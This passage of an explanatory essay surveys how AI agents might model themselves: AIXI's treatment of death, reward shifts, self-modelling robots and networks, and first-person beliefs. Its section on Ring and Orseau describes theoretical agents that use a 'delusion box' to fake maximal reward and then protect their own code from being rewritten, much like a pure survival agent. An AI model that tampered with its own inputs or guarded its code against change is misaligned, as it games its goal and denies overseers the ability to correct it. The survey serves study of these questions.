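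Wyeth and Hutter therefore devised a version that Wyeth now calls "hardened AIXI". At every step, it recalculates from its past percepts which actions it would have chosen, and uses these instead of a record of the actions it actually output. It must also be able to see what its body did, for example through a camera pointed at its arm. Suppose engineers hold a magnet to the processor, and the arm swings right although the calculation gives "left". Ordinary AIXI would record the action as "right". Hardened AIXI takes its action to be "left" and sees the arm swing right, so it can look for a rule that explains how one led to the other. The simplest rule may well involve the physics of the processor. Once it has learned that small disturbances to the processor scramble its commands, it can infer that an anvil would scramble them permanently, perhaps with no further reward.

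A theorem supports the first part of this argument. If a computable rule f corrupts the agent's actions, hardened AIXI receives any given string of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI would in an environment with f built in. The corruption is then another feature of the environment, and AIXI handles such features optimally by its own standard. The inference from magnets to anvils is informal, but it relies on the kind of generalisation that AIXI does best.

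This is a good reply to the claim that a dualistic agent cannot learn to avoid anvils, but a weaker account of how such an agent would survive in practice. Somebody has to arrange the harmless tampering first, and it isn't clear that the agent could learn the same lesson just by finding out that computers exist. The theorem also assumes that the agent recalculates its past choices perfectly. A real approximation improves as it gets more computing time, so it might mistake its own earlier errors for outside interference. Wyeth no longer hopes that the theory of AIXI can deal directly with limited computing power. Even hardened AIXI never represents the end of its own calculation, and it avoids the anvil as a threat to equipment it acts through.

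### Death as missing probability

Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses stop producing output, although critics often assume that all of them predict percepts forever. A program may, for example, get stuck in a loop. No algorithm can identify in advance all the programs that will stop producing output (this is Alan Turing's halting problem), so the theory has to include them. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one. Mathematicians call such a probability distribution a *semimeasure*.

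Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. Suppose that after some action a green light has probability 0.6, a red light has probability 0.3, and no other percept is possible. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that no percept arrives. In general, the chance of death after a history h and an action a is

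$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e}\nu(e \mid ha)$$

Without a new percept, the agent's policy has no input, so the agent takes no further actions. Martin and colleagues find it natural to call this death. Their definition is also general, since a suitable semimeasure can express any sequence of death probabilities.

A more familiar way to model death is as an *absorbing state*, one that the agent can enter but never leave. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent if the absorbing state has reward 0. They start from an environment with missing probability and assign exactly that probability to an added death percept, which has reward 0 and repeats forever once it appears. In the example, the probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to one. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by its probability and its discount. The death percept adds only zeros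 to this sum, so every policy keeps its value, and a reward-maximising agent behaves the same in both environments.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example that shows the effect on a decision. In their "perilous" environment, action 1 pays 1 and is safe, while action 2 pays 2 but carries a one-half chance, each time, that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount halves the weight of each successive reward, starting at 1/2. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which comes to 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth

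$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot\frac{1}{2^t}\cdot\frac{1}{2^t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

where one factor of 1/2^t is the discount and the other is the chance of still receiving rewards at step t. An agent that had to stick to one of these actions would therefore choose the safe one, although it pays half as much per step.

This calculation does not represent the agent or its death. The agent adds up the rewards that may follow each action, and a dangerous action scores lower because fewer rewards will follow it. The agent does not store the value of death, which is zero, either. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it.

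This implicit dependence is more sophisticated than the vacuum cleaner's voltage threshold, because the agent can compare plans it has never tried and weigh each danger against what it would gain. An observer could subtract the agent's probabilities from one to get its estimated chance of dying, much as an experimenter can recover a transition table from a capable agent's choices. The agent itself never needs to do the subtraction. Martin and colleagues caution that their agents are uncomputable, and that the agents people build may behave differently.

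### Why adding a constant changes the choice

When death has an implicit value of zero, subtracting the same amount from every reward can switch an agent from avoiding death to seeking it. Suppose an agent can die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.3 at each. Living is worth 3 and dying is worth 0, so the agent lives. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the reward at each step is −0.7 and living is worth −7. Dying is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death.

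Adding a constant is usually harmless because it affects every option equally. If one ten-step job pays 3 in total and another pays 5, subtracting 1 per step gives −7 and −5, and the second job is still better. This works because both jobs last equally long. If T is the number of steps for which the agent receives rewards, adding c to each of them gives an expected total (leaving out discounts) of

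$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t+c)\right] = E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] + c\,E[T]$$

When every option has the same T, the last term is the same for all of them and cannot change the choice. When the agent's actions affect how long it lives, c acts as a bonus or penalty for each step it survives. In the ten-step example, the choice flips when c falls below −0.3.

Martin and colleagues prove that if no reward is negative, an agent that already knows its true environment never takes an action that kills it for certain, provided that some other action has a positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards are between 0 and 1, and the best when they are between −1 and 0. They suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism, although an agent that wants to die creates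 other dangers.

An agent can still take lesser risks when none of its rewards is negative. Subtracting 1 from the rewards in the perilous environment leaves 0 for the safe action and 1 for the dangerous one, which carries an even chance of death. Always choosing the dangerous action then has a value of 1/3, compared with 0 for always playing safe, so the agent gambles.

A designer can avoid the reversal by giving death an explicit value. If the model represents death as an absorbing state, the designer can subtract 1 from that state's reward too. Ten steps in that state are then worth −10 and ten steps of life are worth −7, so the agent chooses to live, as it did before the change. An agent can therefore choose well without explicitly representing death, but representing it lets designers set how strongly the agent avoids death separately from the scale of its other rewards.

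### What an agent learns from surviving

The agent in those proofs knows how dangerous each action is. AIXI has to learn this, but it cannot learn from dying, which would be the most informative experience about its own death.

Suppose an agent gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses. On one, each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death, and on the other, there is no risk. The risky hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9^20, or about 0.12, to surviving twenty steps, and the safe one gives it a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule, an agent that has survived twenty steps should give the risky hypothesis a probability of

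$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9^{20}}{0.5\times 0.9^{20}+0.5\times 1}\approx 0.11$$

The agent now gives the risky hypothesis a probability of 11 per cent. Under that hypothesis each step carries a 10 per cent risk, so the agent puts the risk of the next step at about 1.1 per cent. After fifty steps, the hypothesis's probability is down to about 0.5 per cent. If the hypothesis is true, the next step is just as dangerous as the first, even though every percept the agent has received has been evidence against the hypothesis.

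Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any risky environment, they consider a safe twin, which removes the risk by scaling up the percepts' probabilities until they add up to one. In the earlier example, 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. Each percept is then at least as probable in the twin as in the original, so no percept can raise AIXI's belief in the original relative to the twin, and only its death could. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it takes falls to zero, whatever the true chance is.

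Given its prior, the agent is correct to answer 11 per cent after twenty steps. Few agents in a very dangerous world will reach this false confidence, since only about 12 per cent of those that face a 10 per cent risk at every step survive twenty of them. The result is more worrying for small risks, which an agent can run many times before one of them kills it. A person in the same position can learn from other people's accidents. AIXI could use such evidence only through a hypothesis that links what happens to other machines with its own future percepts, and the critic's point about similar creatures matters most here.

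AIXI can continue to believe that some actions might kill it. For example, suppose an agent on a clifftop path can walk on or jump. It has two hypotheses, each with probability one half. Walking is safe under both, but jumping would kill it under one and leave it unharmed under the other. Its rewards are positive, so it walks. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts while it walks, so after a thousand steps each still has probability one half. The agent is then certain that it will survive if it keeps walking, but still believes with probability one half that jumping would kill it.

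This follows from a more general limit on what AIXI learns. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take. A cautious agent can therefore stay cautious indefinitely because it never tries the actions it avoids, while an agent that takes risks and survives becomes bolder. Whether AIXI initially avoids the cliff depends on its prior and on what it has inferred from other falls.

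### Death or ignorance?

All these results treat missing probability as a chance of death. In their paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program may stop printing because it models a world in which the agent dies, or because it has nothing more to predict. In the second case, the missing probability means only that the hypothesis doesn't specify what happens next.

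An agent could respond to this kind of ignorance by assuming the worst. Wyeth and Hutter consider every way to distribute the missing probability over possible continuations and value each policy under the least favourable distribution. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so the agent acts exactly as if it would die. In the perilous environment, however, the lowest reward is 1. The value of always choosing the dangerous action is then the earlier 2/3 from the rewards that arrive, plus another 2/3 from the rewards of 1 that the agent assumes will follow after the percepts stop. The total of 4/3 is higher than the value of playing safe, which is still 1, so the agent takes the dangerous action.

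A third option is to ignore the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and scale up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1. The dangerous policy then has a value of 2. In the same environment, the agent is therefore cautious if missing probability is interpreted as death, and reckless under either of the other two interpretations.

Pessimism about the unknown also removes the effect of the reward shift. After the subtraction, the worst that could follow the end of the percepts is a reward of −1 at each step. Over ten steps, stopping now would be worth −10 and carrying on would be worth −7, so the agent carries on. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that this pessimism is justified, although it makes the value of a policy easier to approximate by computer. They also extend AIXI to utility functions that score a finished history directly. A designer could then choose how good or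 bad each ending is, and whether the agent seeks or avoids death would no longer depend on where zero falls on its reward scale.

Missing probability is therefore equivalent to an absorbing state with reward 0 only under some interpretations. It is equivalent if the agent counts only the rewards that arrive, as it does when missing probability means death, or if the agent assumes the worst and the lowest possible reward is 0. The mathematics allows an agent like AIXI to avoid death without representing itself, but even under these interpretations the agent might assign the missing probability to the wrong events and fail to recognise an anvil as dangerous.

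### Agents that can change their inputs and their code

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) takes AIXI closer to the real world in two steps. It first gives the agent a "delusion box", a device the agent can program to alter its observations before it receives them. It then puts the agent's code inside the environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. An outside computer of unlimited speed still runs the code, so these agents are only partly embedded.

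They compare four agents that differ in what they maximise:

- a reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises reward
- a goal-seeking agent, which tries to bring about a certain pattern of observations as early as possible
- a prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it predicts its next input correctly
- a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can.

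A fifth agent, for comparison, scores a point at each step only if its original code is intact. Survival is its whole task.

As long as nothing can alter their code, three of the four agents use the box to cheat. The reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to the maximum of 1. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will do this by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box existing, which is two thirds when r̄ is 0.5. The goal-seeking agent makes the box display the observations that count as success, and the prediction-seeking agent makes it display something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from a display it programmed itself.

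A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box gets the maximum reward at every step as long as its code is there to operate the box. If the environment can rewrite that code, the only remaining threat to the agent's reward is losing it. Ring and Orseau work this out precisely for a simple case in which the only program that can replace the agent's code is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The reward is then 1 when the original code is intact and 0 when it isn't. The survival agent's utility is defined the same way, so the two agents behave identically, even though survival is not part of the reinforcement-learning agent's goal.

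The simple case also assumes that the agent keeps receiving accurate information about the world alongside its false reward, since otherwise it could not see threats coming. The argument covers only an agent that knows its environment from the start, though Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. They present most of their results as arguments rather than theorems.

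Unlike AIXI, this agent sees its current code in each observation, and when it evaluates a plan, it works out what the code at each later step would do. The state of its code is therefore a self-variable, and the agent protects its code because it predicts what would happen without it. AIXI can avoid a deadly action without such a variable. The simpleton's endless zeros still closely resemble the absorbing state in the proof by Martin and colleagues, and they deter the agent for the same reason.

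The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also come to resemble the survival agent, but less closely. To fool themselves, they must replace their real observations with false ones, which blinds them to threats. The goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then turn on the box. It might also pursue its goal without the box if that is safe enough. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because watching for danger means making prediction errors. Even the pure survival agent can end up restricting what it does. If an environment deletes its code for one step each time it tries a certain action, it will eventually give up that action for good, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless.

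The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it cannot score well merely by staying intact. It also protects its code, since it has to remain intelligent to go on learning, and Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it more timid. But unlike the survival agent, it would have a reason to leave a safe place where nothing new happened.

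## What does an approximate model of oneself add?

The agents that Ring and Orseau compared have unlimited computing power, so they can work out exactly what their code would do at every later step. A real machine cannot, so any model it has of itself will be approximate. Engineers have built working approximate models of a robot's body and of a network's own processing. It is harder to establish what these self-models contribute, because a machine without one can often do well by remembering what worked before.

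### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the usual way of evaluating plans leaves no room for changes to the planner. After a history h, a standard agent values its options by

$$v(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(hao),\qquad v(h)=u(h)+\gamma\max_{a}v(ha)$$

where ρ is its estimate of the probability of each observation o, u is utility and γ is the discount on later utility. The calculation runs forward through the possible futures, with the same ρ and the same lists of actions and observations throughout. Suppose a robot could spend an hour fitting a second processor, which would make its predictions more accurate. The formula gives it no credit for this, because today's ρ also stands in for its predictions next week. The robot can't get round the problem by simulating its improved self either, since it would need the second processor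 to do that in time. Hibbard concludes that the formula cannot express damage to the agent or evaluate actions that protect it.

This is too strong if damage includes the loss of a wheel, which ρ can predict like any other event. But the formula leaves out damage to whatever does the predicting and choosing, because it assumes, as AIXI does, that the agent will go on picking the best action. The argument also depends on the agent having limited computing power. Hibbard proves that a dualistic agent with enough computing power to evaluate its options exactly will never rewrite its own policy if it makes only changes that are strict improvements.

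His solution, which he first published in 2014, is for the agent to learn from its own record. At time t it looks back at each earlier step i and scores how well things went from there:

$$pv_t(i)=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u_j}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Here u_j is the utility at step j, and the denominator scales up short records so that the agent can compare recent steps with old ones. (In the full proposal, the utilities come from a learned model of human values, and another condition stops the agent from raising its scores by changing what people want.) The agent learns to predict these scores from its actions, then takes the action with the highest predicted score.

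Suppose γ is 1/2 and a robot has tried two actions. Oiling its joints took one step with utility 0, and the next two steps had utility 10 each, for a score of (0 + 5 + 2.5)/0.875, or about 8.6. Continuing to work gave utilities of 4, 4 and 4, for a score of 8. The robot will therefore stop to oil its joints, although it has no theory of what oil does and hasn't simulated its later self. Hibbard compares this to chess, where engineers can use the known relation between a program's search depth and its rating to predict how well an improved program will play before they build it.

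A complete self-model would have to contain itself, which seems to lead to a regress. Hibbard finds no circularity in his proposal, since an agent with a limited history and limited resources will learn only approximate models of its environment and itself. A model that predicts scores from actions doesn't need to contain a copy of the agent, just as a town map can leave out the copy of itself on the town hall wall.

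The reply works, but it leaves the agent with a very limited self-model. The score for oiling the joints combines the condition of the robot and its surroundings, and the model may not track either one separately. Hibbard describes the design as a formal analogue of DeepMind's Atari player, which learned how valuable its moves were in video games. Few people would say that the Atari player had a model of itself. Hibbard's agent may likewise have no variable that represents itself, only behaviour that has adapted to its condition.

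The model is also limited to what has already happened to the agent. Hibbard therefore adds a training stage in which engineers force upgrades, damage and protective actions on the agent, so that it can learn how they affect its scores before it starts choosing its own actions. This stage resembles the harmless tampering that Wyeth's hardened AIXI needs, and it has a similar weakness, because fatal damage leaves no later scores to learn from.

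The same design helps an agent that a rival can predict. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In Hibbard's simulations, each player stored what it had learned about its opponent in a table that grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player ended up with all the resources. His self-modelling agent can also choose at random, and its model records the decision to randomise but not which side of the coin came up. If its deliberate choices keep losing, random choice will have the better record and the agent will switch to it, without having to work out who is predicting it or how.

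### Robots that learn their own shape

A robot's body is a more definite thing to model. In 2006, engineers at Cornell University tested a four-legged robot that started with no model of how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two tilt sensors. The robot made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 simulated bodies that might explain the recording. It then searched for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, performed it, and used the result to improve them. After 16 movements, it used the best candidate to work out a way of walking in simulation, and then walked.

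The engineers compared this with two simpler ways of choosing the test movements. They ran each version 30 times with the robot intact and 30 times after the lower part of one leg had broken off:

| How the robot chose its 16 movements | Runs that found the right body layout | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with all the modelling afterwards | 7 of 30 | 5.60 cm |
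| At random, with modelling after each movement | 8 of 30 | 4.55 cm |
| By disagreement between candidates | 13 of 30 | 2.17 cm |

Even the best version got the layout wrong in most runs, so the engineers took the self-model from the run in which the candidates agreed most. The robot could apply this test without knowing its true shape. All the tests on the damaged robot started from this model and could change only the lengths of the limbs, so the robot had to work out how much of a leg was missing, but not how its body was arranged. It then found a new gait in simulation and moved forward again.

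The main benefit was fewer physical trials. The robot learned its shape from 16 movements, whereas earlier robots that recovered by trial and error needed hundreds or thousands of tests, any of which might cause further damage. However, each run required about 250,000 simulations. All three versions in the table built a self-model, so comparing them shows that a robot learns its shape better when it chooses informative movements, but not how a robot without a self-model would have done.

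The Cornell robot's engineers gave it the ingredients for its simulations, such as rigid limbs and joints. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) uses neural networks that learn a model of a robot's body from video. A robot arm with four joints moves through its range in front of one ordinary camera. Given a point in space and a set of joint angles, the networks predict whether the arm occupies the point and whether the camera can see it there. Many such predictions together form a silhouette, which training brings closer to the real one. Hu and colleagues trained and validated the model on 10,000 images and tested it on 2,000. The finished model takes up 333 kilobytes.

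The arm can use this model to plan its movements. To trace a spiral with its tip, it searches for joint angles at which the model places the tip on the next point of the curve, so nobody has to supply the equations of its geometry. In a second task, it is given the positions of obstacles in advance and moves around them by rejecting any posture in which its predicted body overlaps one.

Hu and colleagues tested damage by replacing one link of the arm with a bent one. The camera's images no longer matched the predicted silhouettes, which revealed that something had changed. They then retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images, and its predictions moved closer to the bent shape. The self-model recovered, but they don't report whether the bent arm could trace the spiral again. The Cornell robot, which walked on its damaged leg, is therefore better evidence that a self-model restores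 a machine's abilities.

Hu and colleagues compared the self-model with a kind of memory that used the stored image with the most similar joint angles as its prediction. The self-model had a lower error in every test, so it had learned something about postures between the ones it had seen.

Hu and colleagues painted the arm black and blue, placed it against a plain background, and used colour to remove everything else from the images. The arm therefore did not have to solve the self-location problem described earlier, which is finding out which object in the picture is its own body. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) extends this line of work to surface texture, so that the self-model can produce realistic pictures of the robot from new angles. Accuracy is harder to maintain when the joints move further, and the test set contains only small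 changes of posture.

### Recovery without a diagnosis

A robot may not need to diagnose damage to recover from it. Antoine Cully and colleagues showed in 2015 that a damaged six-legged robot could find a new gait in less than two minutes without doing so. Before the robot went into use, the researchers ran a long search in simulation and stored thousands of gaits, each with a predicted speed. Once damaged, the robot tried the most promising gait, measured its real speed, and updated the predicted speeds of similar gaits. It repeated this until it found a gait that worked well enough.

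Suppose the stored map predicts 30 centimetres per second for a gait that relies on the left front leg, and the robot reaches only 5. It will lower its predictions for other gaits that use that leg heavily, and may next try one that mostly drags it. The robot never represents the leg as broken, and it would make the same adjustment if the leg were intact but slipping on oil.

Whether this map is a self-model depends on what we count as the agent's condition. The expected speeds meet the definition of self-variables used here because they describe this robot, they change when its abilities change, and the robot uses them to choose among gaits it has not yet tried on its damaged legs. Together with the rule for adjusting similar gaits, they make the map a rough self-model. The map contains no limbs or joints, so it isn't a model of the robot's body in the Cornell sense. It is close to Hibbard's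 model, which also predicts how well an action will go without explaining why.

The map also depends on a more detailed self-model. The engineers needed a simulation of the intact body to fill the map, although the robot didn't need one to recover. The experiment is good evidence that recovery doesn't require a diagnosis, but much weaker evidence that a robot can recover quickly without any information about itself, because the map had already narrowed a huge number of possible movements to a list of good ones.

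### Rewards that depend on the agent's own condition

Robots that repair their gait still get their goals from outside. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014, the reward itself depends on the agent's internal state. The agent has quantities such as energy or temperature, each with a set point, and it earns reward by bringing them closer to their set points. Keramati and Gutkin allow various measures of the distance, and a simple choice is

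$$D(x_t)=\sum_i (x_i^*-x_{i,t})^2,\qquad r_t=D(x_t)-D(x_{t+1})$$

where x_i is the current level of quantity i and x_i* is its set point. Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 100 and a meal adds 30. At an energy of 60, the meal reduces D from 1,600 to 100, so the reward is 1,500. At an energy of 90, the same meal takes the animal to 120 and raises D from 100 to 400, so the reward is −300. The food is identical, and only the animal's condition has changed.

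An agent with this kind of reward needs some signal that distinguishes hunger from fullness, or it will eat at the wrong times. A trigger that starts it eating when its energy is below 80 may be enough, which is implicit dependence again. A self-variable reduces what the agent has to learn. If the agent knows that the meal adds 30, it can calculate the reward at any energy level, including levels at which it has never eaten. With ten foods and ten energy levels, it has to learn ten effects, while an agent that stores a separate reward for each combination of food and energy level has to learn a hundred.

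The total reward also has a useful property. With a discount of γ, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t = D(x_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D(x_t)$$

The first term is fixed, so an agent that maximises its total reward also keeps its internal quantities near their set points over time. This protects it against only some ways of dying. If rewards stop at death, the total is the same as if D had stayed at its last value forever. Starvation is then very bad, because D is large at the end. But a sudden death just after a meal that brings D to 0 scores as well as any possible future. The agent can therefore track its own condition accurately and still place no value on continuing to exist. When well fed, it would have no reason to avoid a falling object unless its designer assigned a large D to death itself.

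### Networks that model their own processing

A machine can also model how it processes information. One such model is an *attention schema*, which represents where the machine's attention is and how it moves. Attention here means processing one part of the input more thoroughly than the rest. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, holds that the brain uses an attention schema to control attention. Wilterson and Graziano tested the idea in 2021 with an artificial agent that had to follow a moving target with a spotlight of attention to catch it. The agent learned the task when it had a model of its spotlight and did worse without one. The schema helped, even though the agent could in principle have learned the task from its other inputs.

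*Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) reports that several other groups have found benefits from attention schemas. In one experiment, an attention schema helped modestly when an agent worked alone and a lot when several agents had to cooperate. Premakumar and colleagues, who include Graziano, suspect that learning to predict itself makes a network simpler, and so easier for others to predict.

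They tested the first half of this idea on networks that classify handwritten digits, small colour pictures and film reviews. Besides the classification, each network had to predict the activity of some of its own internal units. Training minimised the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L}=w_c L_c+\frac{w_s}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\hat a_k-a_k)^2$$

where L_c measures classification errors, a_k is the activity of unit k, the hat marks the network's prediction of it, and the weights w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks. If a unit's activity is 0.9 and the prediction is 0.5, that unit contributes a squared error of 0.16. Training can reduce this error by improving the prediction, but it can also change the unit so that its activity is easier to predict.

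The networks that predicted themselves were simpler on both measures that Premakumar and colleagues used. Their final weights clustered more tightly around zero, and their real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many dimensions a trained network effectively uses, was lower. This held for all three tasks, and giving more weight to self-prediction usually strengthened the effect. Accuracy hardly changed on digits and pictures, and rose slightly on film reviews. In the two smallest digit networks, the highest weights on self-prediction left too little capacity to learn the main task properly.

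An obvious objection is that a network can predict a layer's activity by copying it. In *Self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a follow-up post from the same team, they report that the output weights do move towards a plain copy but settle on something different, as a compromise with the main task. The post also answers the objection that self-prediction is just weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks a network's weights. If W is the matrix of output weights and A the activity it reads, the two penalties push on W by

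$$2(W-I)AA^{\top}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\lambda W$$

respectively, where I is the matrix that copies its input unchanged and λ sets the strength of weight decay. Self-prediction pulls the weights towards a copy by an amount that depends on the data, while weight decay pulls them towards zero whatever the data. So the two are mathematically different. But this derivation treats the activity A as fixed, and the team's main hypothesis is that training changes A. The experiments also compare self-predicting networks only with networks that had no extra task, so they don't show that weight decay, or predicting something other than oneself, would have simplified the networks less.

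A more basic difficulty is that Premakumar and colleagues removed the self-predicting outputs before they measured complexity, because the comparison required networks of the same structure. The simpler network therefore no longer predicted itself. The benefit came from having trained on self-prediction, and the network did not use a self-model to decide anything. These experiments also didn't test the hope that such networks would cooperate better, which remains a conjecture.

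### Self-model or memory?

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) comes closer to isolating what a self-model contributes to decisions. The system in the main experiments has 24 components, and it disables some of them to measure how its performance changes. From these trials it learns to predict the effects of changes it hasn't tried. This is difficult because components interact. If two of them do the same job, disabling either one might lower accuracy by 1 point, while disabling both lowers it by 30. A system that tested them separately and added the results would predict a drop of only 2 points.

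As the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56, the self-model's average error on untested pairs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, over 30 repetitions. It correctly identified the direction of the interaction in 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but it was unreliable on pairs whose components work better together. When Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the trials, the error was more than five times as high. The system had therefore learned which changes cause which effects, not just how large the effects tend to be.

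Tomaszewski then had the system choose how to reconfigure itself. When it used the self-model's predictions, its choices fell short of the best option by 0.26 on average, on a normalised scale, compared with 0.38 when it ignored them and chose at random. But the self-model did not do significantly better than a simple memory that added up the effects of disabling each component alone. The self-model was nearly perfect when the decision depended on redundant components, and the memory was nearly perfect when the effects added up. In a larger test on picture classification, a related method that predicted which repairs would help did no better than trying repairs directly with the same budget.

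A claim of necessity needs this kind of comparison, and the self-model didn't clearly do better. Its advantage should grow with the number of interactions that matter. A system with 24 components has 276 pairs, which it could test one by one and remember, but it also has 2,024 groups of three and 10,626 groups of four. If those larger groups matter, a model that generalises from a few dozen trials saves a lot of work, especially for a robot that may not survive all the trials. A machine with enough time, spare parts and storage could still manage with the memory.

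## Must an agent know which thing in the world is itself, now and later?

The subject of each self-model described so far was fixed in advance. But a machine that gets its information from maps, messages or shared databases may have to work out which of the things they describe is itself.

Suppose ten identical robots move goods around a warehouse. At eleven o'clock, one of them reads a notice: "The operator will switch off robot 7 at noon." The robot has a map showing each robot's number, position, charge and current task. It is robot 7, but it has no information about which of the ten it is.

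The robot can make any decision that doesn't depend on its own number. For example, it can work out that somebody must take over robot 7's deliveries and radio the dispatcher to arrange this. But it can't decide well whether to start a long job. Suppose the long job takes two hours and has utility 10, or 0 if the robot stops halfway, while a half-hour job has utility 8. If the robot knew it was robot 7, it would take the half-hour job. But it gives each number a probability of one tenth, so the long job has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it starts the long job and stops in the middle of an aisle at noon. If all ten robots reason like this, their jobs have a total utility of 90. If each knew its number, the total would be 98. These utilities depend only on the goods, so the robot needs to know which one it is even if it places no value on staying switched on.

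The robot could turn on the spot and check which robot on the live map is turning. But if all ten run the same program, they may all turn at once, so each should choose a random series of left and right turns. After twenty turns, almost certainly only one series on the map will match the robot's own. The map alone isn't enough for this test, because the robot has to compare it with the commands it has just sent to its own wheels.

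### Beliefs that a map cannot supply

John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Perry finally realised that he himself was that shopper (Perry 1979, *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*). He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are *indexicals*, which means that what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls an indexical essential when the explanation fails without it.

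Even a belief about the right person may not prompt the right action. Perry imagines seeing a man with a torn sack in mirrors at the ends of the aisle and failing to recognise himself. He would then believe that the man was making a mess, and would speed up to catch him. The same problem arises with time. A professor who has believed all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now. Robot 7 therefore needs to know both which robot it is and how close it is to noon.

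Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about the world they share, though neither knows which god he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis defines a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so learning a proposition means ruling out the worlds in which it is false. The gods have already ruled out every world but their own, so they have no propositions left to learn. Each god still lacks a belief that ascribes a property to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Lewis calls such beliefs *de se*, Latin for "about oneself".

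An opponent could argue that the gods are missing a fact. Perhaps there is a second possible world exactly like the first, except that the gods have changed places, and neither god knows which world is his. Lewis replies that this knowledge wouldn't help, because a god who knew he lived in the first world still wouldn't know which of its two mountains he was on.

The problem also differs from not realising that two names refer to the same thing. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star can look it up in an astronomy book. Torre and Weber argue in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that objective information alone cannot settle questions about oneself in this way. A more detailed map, for example, would not help robot 7.

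Lewis thinks that decision theory needs only a small change to accommodate these beliefs. The agent assigns probabilities to pairs of a world and an inhabitant, rather than to worlds alone. The expected utility of an act A is then

$$EU(A)=\sum_{w,i}P(w,i)\,U_A(w,i)$$

where P(w,i) is the probability that the agent is inhabitant i of world w, and U_A(w,i) is the utility of doing A in that position. In the warehouse, there is one world and there are ten possible inhabitants, and the formula gives the long job its expected utility of 9.

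An agent may need to know which thing in the world it is because of what it wants or because of what it can do. Lewis takes up Perry's example of Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is either in Stanford's main library, where the way out is down, or in Harvard's Widener Library, where it is up. He has also read that there is an amnesiac lost in each. If both go down, the one at Stanford escapes and the one at Harvard doesn't. Lingens wants to escape himself, so he can't tell whether this outcome is good until he knows which of the two he is. If he instead wanted only for as many amnesiacs as possible to escape, he could judge the outcome without knowing which one he was. He would still need to know in order to choose a direction, because he controls only his own movements.

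### Can an agent act without first-person beliefs?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical* that action does not require first-person beliefs. Their *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017) defends this view with the example of François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that François believes that he himself is about to be shot. Cappelen and Dever think it is enough that he wants François not to be shot, and believes that François is about to be shot and that ducking would save François.

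This explanation has to account for why François ducks while Anais, a bystander who believes and wants the same things, does not. Cappelen and Dever suggest that each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform. François can make François duck and Anais can't, so only François's intention leads to action. They claim only that an agent could work this way, not that people do.

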